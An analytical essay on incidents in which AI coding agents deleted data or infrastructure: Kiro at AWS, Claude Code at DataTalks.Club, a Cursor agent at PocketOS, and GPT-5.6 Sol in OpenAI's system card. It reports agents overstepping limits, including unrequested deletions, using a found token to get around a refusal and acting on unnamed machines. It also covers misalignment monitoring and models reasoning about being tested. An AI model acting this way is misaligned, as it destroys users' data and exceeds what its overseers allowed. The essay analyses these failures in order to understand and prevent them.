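Coding agents often fail this way. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. People marked the error that eventually caused each failure, using labels drafted by another model. The largest share of these errors, 30.7%, came from acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the system. Half of the errors had occurred by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

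One of their examples closely resembles the account in which `mkdir` failed. An agent running GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder with `cd`. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It spent the next 20 or so steps building a website in the wrong folder, until Git reported that the folder wasn't a project. No data was lost, but if the agent had deleted old files before building, it would have deleted them from the wrong folder.

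These were failures to finish benchmark tasks, so the 30.7% isn't an estimate of how many deletions come from false beliefs. The models were also mostly from 2025. But *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents whose tools returned faulty results. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. The agents usually went wrong when they first accepted the bad data, before they had retried anything or drifted from the task.

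The delay makes such errors hard for an observer to catch. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read runs in progress and judge whether each had passed the point of no return. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognised only 28.8% of the cases that had passed it. An approval prompt has a similar weakness if it shows a person the `move` but not the `mkdir` several screens earlier that may have failed.

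### Destroying data without a delete command

Microsoft describes a move as adding an item to its new location and deleting it from the old one. Every move therefore includes a deletion, which is harmless only if the item was added to the new location as intended. Copying or saving a file can also destroy an existing file with the same name. By default, the Linux command `mv` silently replaces an existing file at the destination, though it refuses to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist.

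Data loss of this kind is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% concerned writing, such as replacing source code with placeholders or cutting a file down to zero bytes, and 39% concerned deletion. A harness that required approval only before commands like `rm` would miss most of the writing cases, as would a model that had learned to be careful around the word "delete" but not to check what a command would replace.

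In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People choose which incidents to report, so the true share could be quite different. Still, an agent that doesn't notice the damage afterwards probably didn't expect it beforehand, so these cases seem more likely to be probability errors than cases where the agent saw the danger and went ahead.

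## Amazon's Kiro and DataTalks.Club, 2025 to 2026: infrastructure deleted as a way to fix it

Gemini CLI lost track of Gupta's files while trying to keep them, but in two later incidents coding agents chose deletion to fix a problem. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in order to rebuild it. In February 2026, Claude Code was clearing away duplicate servers for Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, when it deleted the community's live database and all the infrastructure around it.

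When an agent chooses to delete a system and the result is a disaster, the obvious explanation is a stakes error, because the agent knew the system would disappear. The Kiro outage may have been a stakes error, though there is little public evidence. The DataTalks.Club deletion probably wasn't, because Claude Code seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting.

### Deleting an environment in order to repair it

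An environment is everything a piece of software needs to run, including its servers, network, databases and settings. After months of small manual changes, it can end up in a state that nobody fully understands. If something then breaks, engineers often find it quicker to delete the environment and build a new one from a written description than to hunt for the fault. Cloud companies supply tools for this, such as AWS's CloudFormation, which reads a template listing the parts and creates them.

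This is routine for test environments. It's safe if the description is complete and any irreplaceable data is stored elsewhere, since a template can specify a database but not the records customers have put in it. For a live service, careful engineers also build the replacement first, move the users across, and delete the old environment only once the new one works.

Deleting first takes the service offline until the rebuild is finished. The rebuild may also run into problems the old environment had hidden, such as a setting somebody changed by hand and never wrote down. By then there is no working version to go back to, so a job that should take ten minutes can take all day.

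### The Kiro outage and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times first reported the Kiro outage on 19 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and called the outage foreseeable.

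Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions in AWS). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, and only in one of 39 geographic regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

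Amazon's rebuttal contradicts the Financial Times account less than its tone suggests. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which accepts that they were involved. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the action as a CloudFormation teardown and replacement, but gives no source. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. None of the reports describes a deletion in that outage.

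Amazon is probably right that the permissions were too broad. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Amazon also has an internal postmortem to draw on, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

But permissions explain only how Kiro could delete the environment, not why it chose to. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, but an ordinary script deletes only what its author told it to delete, whereas Kiro reportedly chose the method itself. A human engineer with the same permissions could have made the same choice, but we would then blame the engineer's judgement as well as the permissions, so "user error, not AI" is a false choice.

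It's also unclear whether the access problem was one user's mistake. The Decoder relays the newspaper's finding that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the outage, which suggests a gap in company policy. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame Kiro.

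### Was the Kiro deletion a stakes error?

If the sources quoted the word "recreate" accurately, Kiro planned to rebuild the environment and so expected somebody to want it afterwards. It can't have thought it was deleting junk. It must have either underestimated the harm of being without the environment in the meantime or not considered it.

Different errors could still lead an agent to issue the same delete command. Suppose an outage costs $100 a minute, and a rebuild takes 10 minutes if it goes smoothly and 13 hours if it goes badly. Deleting first then costs either $1,000 or $78,000. An agent aiming only for a clean environment might treat the downtime as costing nothing, which is a stakes error. Another might accept the $1,000 cost but assume the rebuild can't go wrong, which is a probability error. A third might make a probability error by believing that it's working on a test copy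 with no users.

The size of the loss is also disputed. If no customer complained, an agent that thought people could manage without a spending dashboard for a while was not far wrong. Quinn objects that Amazon played down the outage by calling it one region of 39, when it took down Cost Explorer for AWS's whole mainland China partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately. Amazon said in a statement to The Decoder that the outage affected one of the two regions there. Either way, losing the service for 13 hours was much worse than spending a minute to ask an engineer.

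The Kiro outage is a good candidate for misjudged harm, but it is poorly documented. The public record doesn't include the prompt, the commands or the reasoning trace, and the central claim comes from anonymous employees who spoke to a newspaper. No report mentions Kiro ignoring an instruction. A line in the trace identifying the environment as live would rule out the explanation that Kiro mistook it for a test copy.

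### Terraform and its state file

The DataTalks.Club case is much better documented, because Grigorev wrote a detailed account of it. The deletion depended on a file kept by Terraform, which, like CloudFormation, builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description.

The description specifies what should exist. Terraform also keeps a *state file*, which records the real servers, networks and databases it already manages. `terraform plan` compares the two and lists the changes needed. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

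Suppose the description specifies one database and the state file records that Terraform has already built it. `plan` then proposes no changes. If the state file is missing, `plan` proposes to create a database, even though the first is still running. `terraform destroy` deletes what the state file lists, so it deletes the live database if the file is correct and nothing if the file is empty. Whether the command is harmless or disastrous therefore depends on a file that it doesn't mention.

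### How the DataTalks.Club database was lost

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he decided to add the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude urged him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a private network.

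He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old one. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the plan listed about a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it began creating them before he could react. By the time he stopped it, it had duplicated some of the live infrastructure.

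Grigorev then asked Claude to work out which resources were new, so it could delete only those. In the interview, he said he told it explicitly not to touch production and to show him the list first. His earlier written account doesn't mention asking for a list.

While Claude was deleting duplicates one at a time, Grigorev fetched the archived Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it, intending the old records to be used for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the one for the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. When Claude could not finish the job with individual commands, it said it would run `terraform destroy`, calling this "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources.

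At about 11 pm, the command deleted the course platform's database, servers, load balancers and private network. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev told Rootly that he didn't panic at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night. But the snapshots were gone too. He hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, he writes, the records of older courses would have been lost for good.

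### The wrong target

Claude meant to delete something, but its stated reason makes sense only if it was thinking of the duplicates. It wanted a simpler way to finish the cleanup Grigorev had asked for, which didn't involve the live database. Claude most likely misjudged the probability of harm because it falsely believed that the state file listed only the new resources.

The missing state file caused the duplicates, but without that file `destroy` would not have harmed the live platform. The database became vulnerable only when the correct state file returned. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account, saying that a setup mistake on the new laptop had confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete, but this merges the two events.

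Claude had more information about this than Grigorev did, since it had unpacked the archive itself. It could also have checked easily, because Terraform can list what a `destroy` would remove without removing anything. The live database would have been on that list. This check would have exposed Claude's false belief, whereas checking whether Gemini CLI's destination folder existed might only have confirmed that agent's. Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which runs without waiting for anyone to confirm the list.

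If the records were worth $100,000 and reading the list cost a cent, skipping the check made sense only if the chance of deleting production data was below one in ten million. Claude had no grounds for such confidence minutes after unpacking a production archive. More likely, it never considered whether the state file had changed and chose the tidier of two ways to finish the task.

Using `terraform destroy` was tidier, but it also removed a safeguard. To delete resources one at a time, Claude had to name each one, which meant working out which were duplicates. `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file, so it didn't require that check.

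A stakes error is harder to support. It would explain the deletion only if Claude knew that the course database was on the list and thought that losing it hardly mattered. Nothing in either of Grigorev's accounts suggests this. Claude's earlier advice to keep the two projects separate is weak evidence against it, because Claude may have been following a convention about tidy projects rather than worrying about the data. Grigorev did underestimate the stakes, because he thought the snapshots would remain if the database was deleted.

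### What the approvals change

Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He says he knew it was about to run the `destroy` command and didn't stop it. It's less clear whether he explicitly approved it. In his written account, he says only that the idea looked logical and that he let the agent continue. In the Rootly interview, he recalls Claude asking "how about I just run terraform destroy?" and thinking that it made sense. Rootly summarizes this as approval. But permission prompts were switched off, so Claude didn't need an answer, and Grigorev may not have given one.

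His agreement weakens the case that Claude discounted an instruction. If he accepted the new method, he arguably dropped his request to see a list first, but if he merely failed to object, the request still stood and Claude should have shown him what `destroy` would remove. But he never withdrew the order to leave production alone. He agreed to a way of deleting duplicates, and Claude used it on the live platform. Claude probably broke that order without realising it, rather than discounting it.

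Grigorev's approval is no evidence that the deletion was a reasonable risk, because he made the same probability error as Claude and thought that the command would remove only the duplicates. A second opinion is useful when the second person has different information, but the only relevant difference here was that Claude had handled the state file and Grigorev had not. He shares the responsibility, because he teaches Terraform and could have caught the mistake by reading the list of deletions.

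We don't know what the engineers at Amazon approved. The company says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, so somebody must have either changed that setting or authorised the action. If an engineer read a proposal to delete a live environment and agreed to it, the engineer made the worst misjudgement. If Kiro had standing permission to fix the problem by any means, Kiro itself chose deletion. The employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work without intervention fits the second possibility better.

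Peer review would help in either case if the reviewer has better information than the agent. Quinn describes a later incident at Amazon's retail business in which an AI tool drew on outdated internal documents and an engineer followed its bad advice. A person was in charge there too, but had the same false information as the tool.

AWS now describes a workflow in which Kiro edits a CloudFormation template and a developer reviews the edit before anything runs. This is safer than letting Kiro act directly on the live system, but some one-line edits cause CloudFormation to replace a whole database, so the reviewer needs to see the resulting deletions as well as the changed text. The team that runs Kiro's own servers is stricter. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, says the team's agent for diagnosing faults has read-only access to AWS accounts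 and that an engineer decides what to do about each diagnosis.

Grigorev first barred agents from running any Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone disables it, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. These measures work whichever judgement fails. Moving the state file to online storage, which he calls the most important change, mainly prevents the confusion that produced the duplicates. It wouldn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the command would then always list the live platform for deletion. His later decision to give the new project its own Terraform setup, as Claude had originally advised, reduces that risk more, because a `destroy` run there can't reach the course database.

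## PocketOS, April 2026: a database and its backups deleted in one call

Grigorev had asked Claude Code to delete something, but nobody had asked for a deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It deleted the production database, and the backups kept by the company's hosting provider, Railway, disappeared too.

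Most of the public evidence comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane expected the companies involved to tell him he should have used a better model, so he stresses that this was Anthropic's flagship.

### One request, nine seconds

Crane doesn't say what the task was. During it, the agent ran into a "credential mismatch", which means a password or key didn't match the one a service required. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk where a database keeps its files. To delete the volume, it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act for an account. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove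 web addresses for the company's services.

The agent sent a single web request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Within ten minutes, Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals for this", meaning tests of how AI agents behave.

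On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could access, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up in those three months, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

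Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's "30+ hours" was how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their records, so the full outage was probably shorter.

Railway recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer was "back up with all their data". *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database mentions the recovery, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still describes the backups as unrecoverable. The recovery doesn't make the agent's decision any better, since nothing suggests the agent knew Railway had other copies.

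### Why one request reached so much

Railway's volumes are easy to misunderstand. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in one environment. A reply in the forum thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently* explains that creating a volume without naming an environment creates only the "volume concept".

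The agent's request gave a volume ID but no environment. Suppose a project has a volume called `pg-data`, with one instance in staging and another in production. A request like the agent's could delete both, so someone who deleted `pg-data` thinking it was only the staging disk could lose the production data too. This may have happened at PocketOS, or the agent may have sent the ID of a volume that only production used. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which.

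Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway let users limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. Crane's token had access to everything in his account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work needed.

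Crane seems to be wrong that tokens can't be limited to one environment, but right that they can't be limited to particular operations. None of the tokens Abdelwahab describes could be limited to managing web addresses, although apps that log in on a user's behalf can have narrower permissions. A staging-only token would probably have saved the production data, but Crane's team may have needed the token to manage production addresses.

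Crane says the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the volume itself. Railway had warned in its documentation, before the incident, that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". About a year earlier, a customer called tlonny, who feared wiping production by accident, had asked for protection against this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups, which then looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also kept off-site "disaster backups" in case it lost a data centre. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data from its own backups. DataTalks.Club had recovered its data in much the same way, from a copy that only AWS staff could see.

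### A repair that nobody asked for

Trying to get past an obstacle is a normal part of programming. Crane would have had little to complain about if the agent had corrected a setting or reported that a password was wrong, but it chose a repair that destroyed data.

Crane doesn't explain why deleting a disk would fix a credential mismatch. The mismatch may have involved the database's password. Some databases store their password on the disk during setup, so they accept a new one if they are set up again with an empty disk. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, writes that the agent meant to delete the disk and recreate it. That would fit this explanation, though Crane mentions only the deletion. Kiro reportedly chose the same kind of repair.

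If that was the plan, the agent may not have misjudged how much the data mattered. Staging data is often replaceable, and Crane doesn't say that PocketOS had anything valuable in staging. An agent that thought only staging was at risk could reasonably have expected a small loss.

The agent still should have asked. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and asking on a Friday afternoon would probably have taken a few minutes. Perhaps it overestimated how much stopping to ask would disrupt its work. It may also have discounted an instruction, depending on what its rules said.

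### What the written rules forbade

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted two rules. One was never to guess, written in capitals with an expletive. The other was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a force-push or a hard reset, "unless the user explicitly requests them". Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's rules. The Git rule was probably Cursor's and the rule about guessing the project's, but he doesn't publish either set in full. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, nobody has publicly reconstructed the instructions that reached the agent.

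The rule is about Git, and every example in it is a Git operation, so read literally, it doesn't cover `volumeDelete`, a request to a cloud provider. Coding agents also routinely delete caches and build folders, so an author who wanted to forbid every unrequested deletion would presumably have written a broader rule.

But the damage from a force-push is often repairable, because another programmer may still have a copy of the old history. A user who wants to be asked before a force-push surely wants to be asked before an agent deletes a disk. The agent made the same argument afterwards, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push".

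The broad reading better reflects what Crane wanted, but the rule doesn't plainly cover the deletion. An agent that read it narrowly would have concluded that no order applied, so it would have misread the instruction rather than discounted it. The Git rule is therefore weak evidence that the PocketOS agent ignored an order it understood. The freeze in Lemkin's project file on Replit was clearer, because it ruled out all changes without permission.

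The rule against guessing does apply to cloud services, but an agent can follow it only if it notices that it is guessing. The agent broke the rule either way, but it discounted the rule only if it had doubts that the volume belonged only to staging and went ahead anyway. Its reasoning trace from before the deletion might show whether it had doubts, but Crane published only the explanation the agent gave afterwards.

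Crane also overstates what the agent admitted when he writes that it confessed to violating every safety rule it had. The agent's list of broken "principles" includes its failure to read Railway's documentation. Neither of the rules it quoted required it to do so, and the item looks like criticism made with hindsight.

### A token made for something else

Neither quoted rule mentions credentials that the agent finds, so using the token wasn't a clear breach of a written order either. But the agent had to go looking for the token, which suggests that nobody had equipped it to delete volumes. It should have taken this as a sign that it lacked permission. Crane doesn't say whether the file showed that the token was for managing web addresses. If it did, the agent also ignored a fairly obvious limit.

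The token should also have raised the agent's estimate of the risk to production, because a token from an unrelated file might give access to anything in the account. The agent could have safely assumed that production was out of reach if it had confirmed that the token worked only in staging.

Kaya and colleagues observed similar behaviour in tests with small open-weight models. They put a superuser credential, which allows any operation on a database, in an ordinary table and gave the agents accounts with restricted permissions. The agents came across the credential in only 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In most cases, the database had already rejected a request from the agent, and the agent used the credential to make a change to the structure of the data that its own account couldn't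 make.

These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers made this count only after seeing their first results. In the one task designed to test the behaviour, the agents never found the credential in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials they guessed the names of administrator accounts, and the database rejected every attempt. Still, the tests show that some agents try to get around a refusal and will use a credential they find to do so.

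### The assumption that only staging was at risk

The agent told Crane that it had "guessed" that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared a volume ID. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but there are other reasons to think the agent believed this. It was trying to fix a problem in staging, and deleting the production database would not have helped. Railway's distinction between volumes and instances also makes this mistake easy to make.

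Railway's diagnosis is similar. Abdelwahab writes that an agent often misunderstands how production differs from staging, and can delete a volume without registering that a business depends on it.

The agent made a probability error. A stakes error is a poor explanation because nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent knew it might destroy the production database.

The agent's failure to check points to the same error. Railway documented how to list a project's volumes and look up a volume in a particular environment, and warned that `volumeDelete` would permanently delete the volume "and all its data". Looking up the volume would have taken one more request, so the agent was either almost certain that production was safe or never considered the question. It had no good reason to be certain, because the token's scope was unknown and the agent said it hadn't read the documentation.

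A hasty check could still have misled the agent. If both environments shared the volume, looking it up in staging would have seemed to confirm that it was a staging volume. The agent needed to check whether the volume also existed outside staging. Gemini CLI's agent would also have needed an independent check.

### The dispute over blame

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse. He notes that Cursor's documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" against commands that could damage production, and that Cursor recommends human approval for privileged operations. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, a setting that should stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves.

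Crane quotes no response from Cursor about his own case. He also doesn't say which approval settings he was using, so it's unclear whether a guardrail failed or was never switched on. A Railway user, document8n, repeated a claim in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the agent was in plan mode. Crane's post doesn't confirm this claim, but if it is true, Cursor should have blocked the request whatever the model decided.

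He complains that Railway deleted a production volume without any confirmation, deleted the backups with it and issued tokens that were too powerful. He adds that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway was promoting a server through which AI agents could manage its customers' projects.

Railway answered that its API had always run whatever an authenticated program requested, because automated deployment scripts rely on that. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's first reaction that the deletion shouldn't have been possible. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that Railway was inconsistent, because people who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that used the API had no such protection.

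Many programmers who discussed the case online blamed Crane, who had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. One participant in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, wrote that people who didn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Other programmers pointed out that a web request has no step where someone can type "DELETE", and that a program could supply the word as easily as it sent the request. But Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete on its own, such as one sent by email or text message.

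These criticisms are compatible. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how to trace losses caused by AI, calls the failure "layered" because the agent had access to a token with broad permissions and Railway let the same deletion remove both the database and its backups. PocketOS could have reduced the loss by keeping its own recent backup, and Railway by delaying the deletion.

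### What a safer API would have changed

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, and it also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with this delay he would probably have had a short outage instead of a lost weekend. Railway also said it would make the scope of each token clearer. It encourages agents to connect through its hosted server, where tokens expire quickly and users choose which projects the agent can reach. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), people and agents can now restore a database to an earlier moment from the command line, which creates a separate copy and leaves the existing database intact.

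Abdelwahab claims that the hosted server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent with a false belief can misuse a tool it has permission to use. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, also suggests that the 48 hours apply only to deleted volumes, not to wiped ones, which are emptied but left in place. In August 2026 Railway was still warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and it recommended that customers also make copies they control.

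These changes limit the loss but don't explain why the agent chose on its own to delete, as Kiro did. If Railway had already delayed deletions in April, PocketOS would have lost perhaps an hour instead of a weekend, and if the token had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have refused the request. But the agent hadn't read about Railway's safeguards or tested the token's limits, so it would have had the same reasons to try.

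If Railway's API had replied that the volume contained production data and required a second request, the agent would have had evidence against its false belief before it did any damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings that named both a hazard and its consequence reduced harm in all five models tested. Such a warning might have saved the production database, but the agent could still have deleted the staging data without asking.

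## GPT-5.6 Sol, June to August 2026: graded as misalignment and described as an honest mistake

Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, but in a case at OpenAI, a user authorised a deletion and the agent carried it out on the wrong machines. The agent was running GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a new family of models, and the case appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a small group of partners got access on 26 June, and the general release followed on 9 July. By 13 July, one user had reported that Sol had deleted most of his home directory, and another that it had emptied his production database.

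OpenAI treated the internal case as misaligned behaviour, but the head of its Codex team called the home-directory deletions "an honest mistake". Both descriptions may be right, because the model went wrong in a different way in each case.

### Three machines that the user had not named

The user had given the agent permission to delete three remote virtual machines, which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs as software on a shared one, and developers often create several and delete them after use. The agent searched for the three machines in one namespace, a part of a system within which every name is unique, and didn't find them. It then chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running there and force-removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project that Git manages. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree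 with uncommitted changes, but forcing the removal overrides this. The agent later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

All of this comes from a short summary by OpenAI's automated misalignment monitor. The summary doesn't include the agent's commands or reasoning trace, or whether the agent went on to delete the machines themselves.

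The agent may have made a probability error. If the user asked for `test-box-1` and the agent found `testbox-1`, many engineers would assume these were the same machine, and an agent that did so would have thought it was deleting what the user had named. If the real names had nothing in common, the guess had no basis. OpenAI identifies the machines by number, so we can't tell how similar the names were.

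Or the agent may have read its permission too broadly, treating "delete these three machines" as "delete three machines". OpenAI leans towards this explanation for misaligned coding behaviour in general, which it attributes to a mix of eagerness to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An agent with that habit sets F, the term for a forbidden action, to 0 unless an instruction forbids the exact action it is about to take. Naming three machines implies that the agent should leave the others alone, but the user presumably never said so explicitly.

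The permissive reading fits better. An agent that had only confused the machines would have had to believe that all three names the user gave were wrong. It also had two signs that somebody was using the machines, since processes were running on them and it removed the worktrees by force. The agent could easily have asked, because the user was following closely enough to object. Still, a stakes error could have contributed if the agent thought the worktrees held nothing of value.

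### How OpenAI graded and counted such actions

OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval, switching off monitoring systems and uploading possibly sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only if the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not seen Sol do anything at level 4, and only artificial tests of the monitor have ever produced a level 4 grade.

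The card doesn't give a grade for the virtual-machine case, but the case follows a discussion of level 3 actions and seems to meet the definition. Another example in the card resembles the PocketOS case. A job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden credential stores on the local machine and copied an access token to another machine. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to do this.

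OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 using a method it calls deployment simulation. It took recordings of its own staff's sessions with GPT-5.5 and with an unfinished version of Sol, cut each one off partway and had both models continue from the same point. Any difference between the models therefore can't be due to one having harder tasks.

Commands change the systems they run on, so OpenAI couldn't run the new ones on the original computers. Instead, it had another model simulate the computer's responses. If the agent listed a folder, the simulator supplied a plausible listing. The simulator had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool calls and their results, read-only access to connected services, and the original session. To test the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed Sol a simulated session beside the real one and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one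 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The monitor then graded the last turn of each continuation, using the agent's reasoning trace as evidence.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in these simulations. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol, which is good evidence that the simulator didn't create the difference. The company thinks the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Prompts that stress persistence can add to the increase. Such prompts in effect raise c, the penalty an agent attaches to stopping.

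OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low, but a low rate can still produce many incidents. As a hypothetical example, if one session in 100,000 ended in a serious unwanted deletion and users ran ten million sessions a month, there would be 100 such deletions a month. OpenAI also warns that its results describe its own staff's work better than they describe outside use. Its staff may set harder tasks than most customers or keep better backups. The company still advises users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

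### A test in which Sol did almost as well as its predecessor

OpenAI also reports in the card a test of accidental data destruction. The agent gets a coding task in a workspace where the testers have planted a user's changes and data in ways meant to cause mistakes. For example, it might have to repair a function in a file that the user has half rewritten. One score measures how well the agent avoids overwriting the user's changes and data, and the other also requires it to complete the task correctly.

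| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol as still strong at avoiding overwrites and only slightly below GPT-5.5. But if the scores are shares of test runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, which makes Sol's failure rate about 40% higher. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score because it completed slightly more of the tasks in which it did no damage.

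The change may be related to prompts. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even when those instructions were absent, because it also wanted the model to work more autonomously.

Sol did somewhat worse than GPT-5.5 in both the test and the simulation. But a respectable score on the test is weak evidence of how a model will act in a case like the virtual machines, because a model that edits files carefully can still be careless about permission. The test covers changes and data in the agent's own workspace, where the agent can look at a file before editing it. In the virtual-machine case, the agent needed to work out what was on machines that somebody else might be using, and whether it had permission to touch them.

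Sol may also behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI monitored reasoning traces for what it calls metagaming, or reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, but almost never in the simulated sessions. OpenAI notes that a model might also be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment where nothing matters. That would be a probability error, but it is a poor explanation for the level 3 actions in the simulated sessions, because Sol almost never reasoned this way there.

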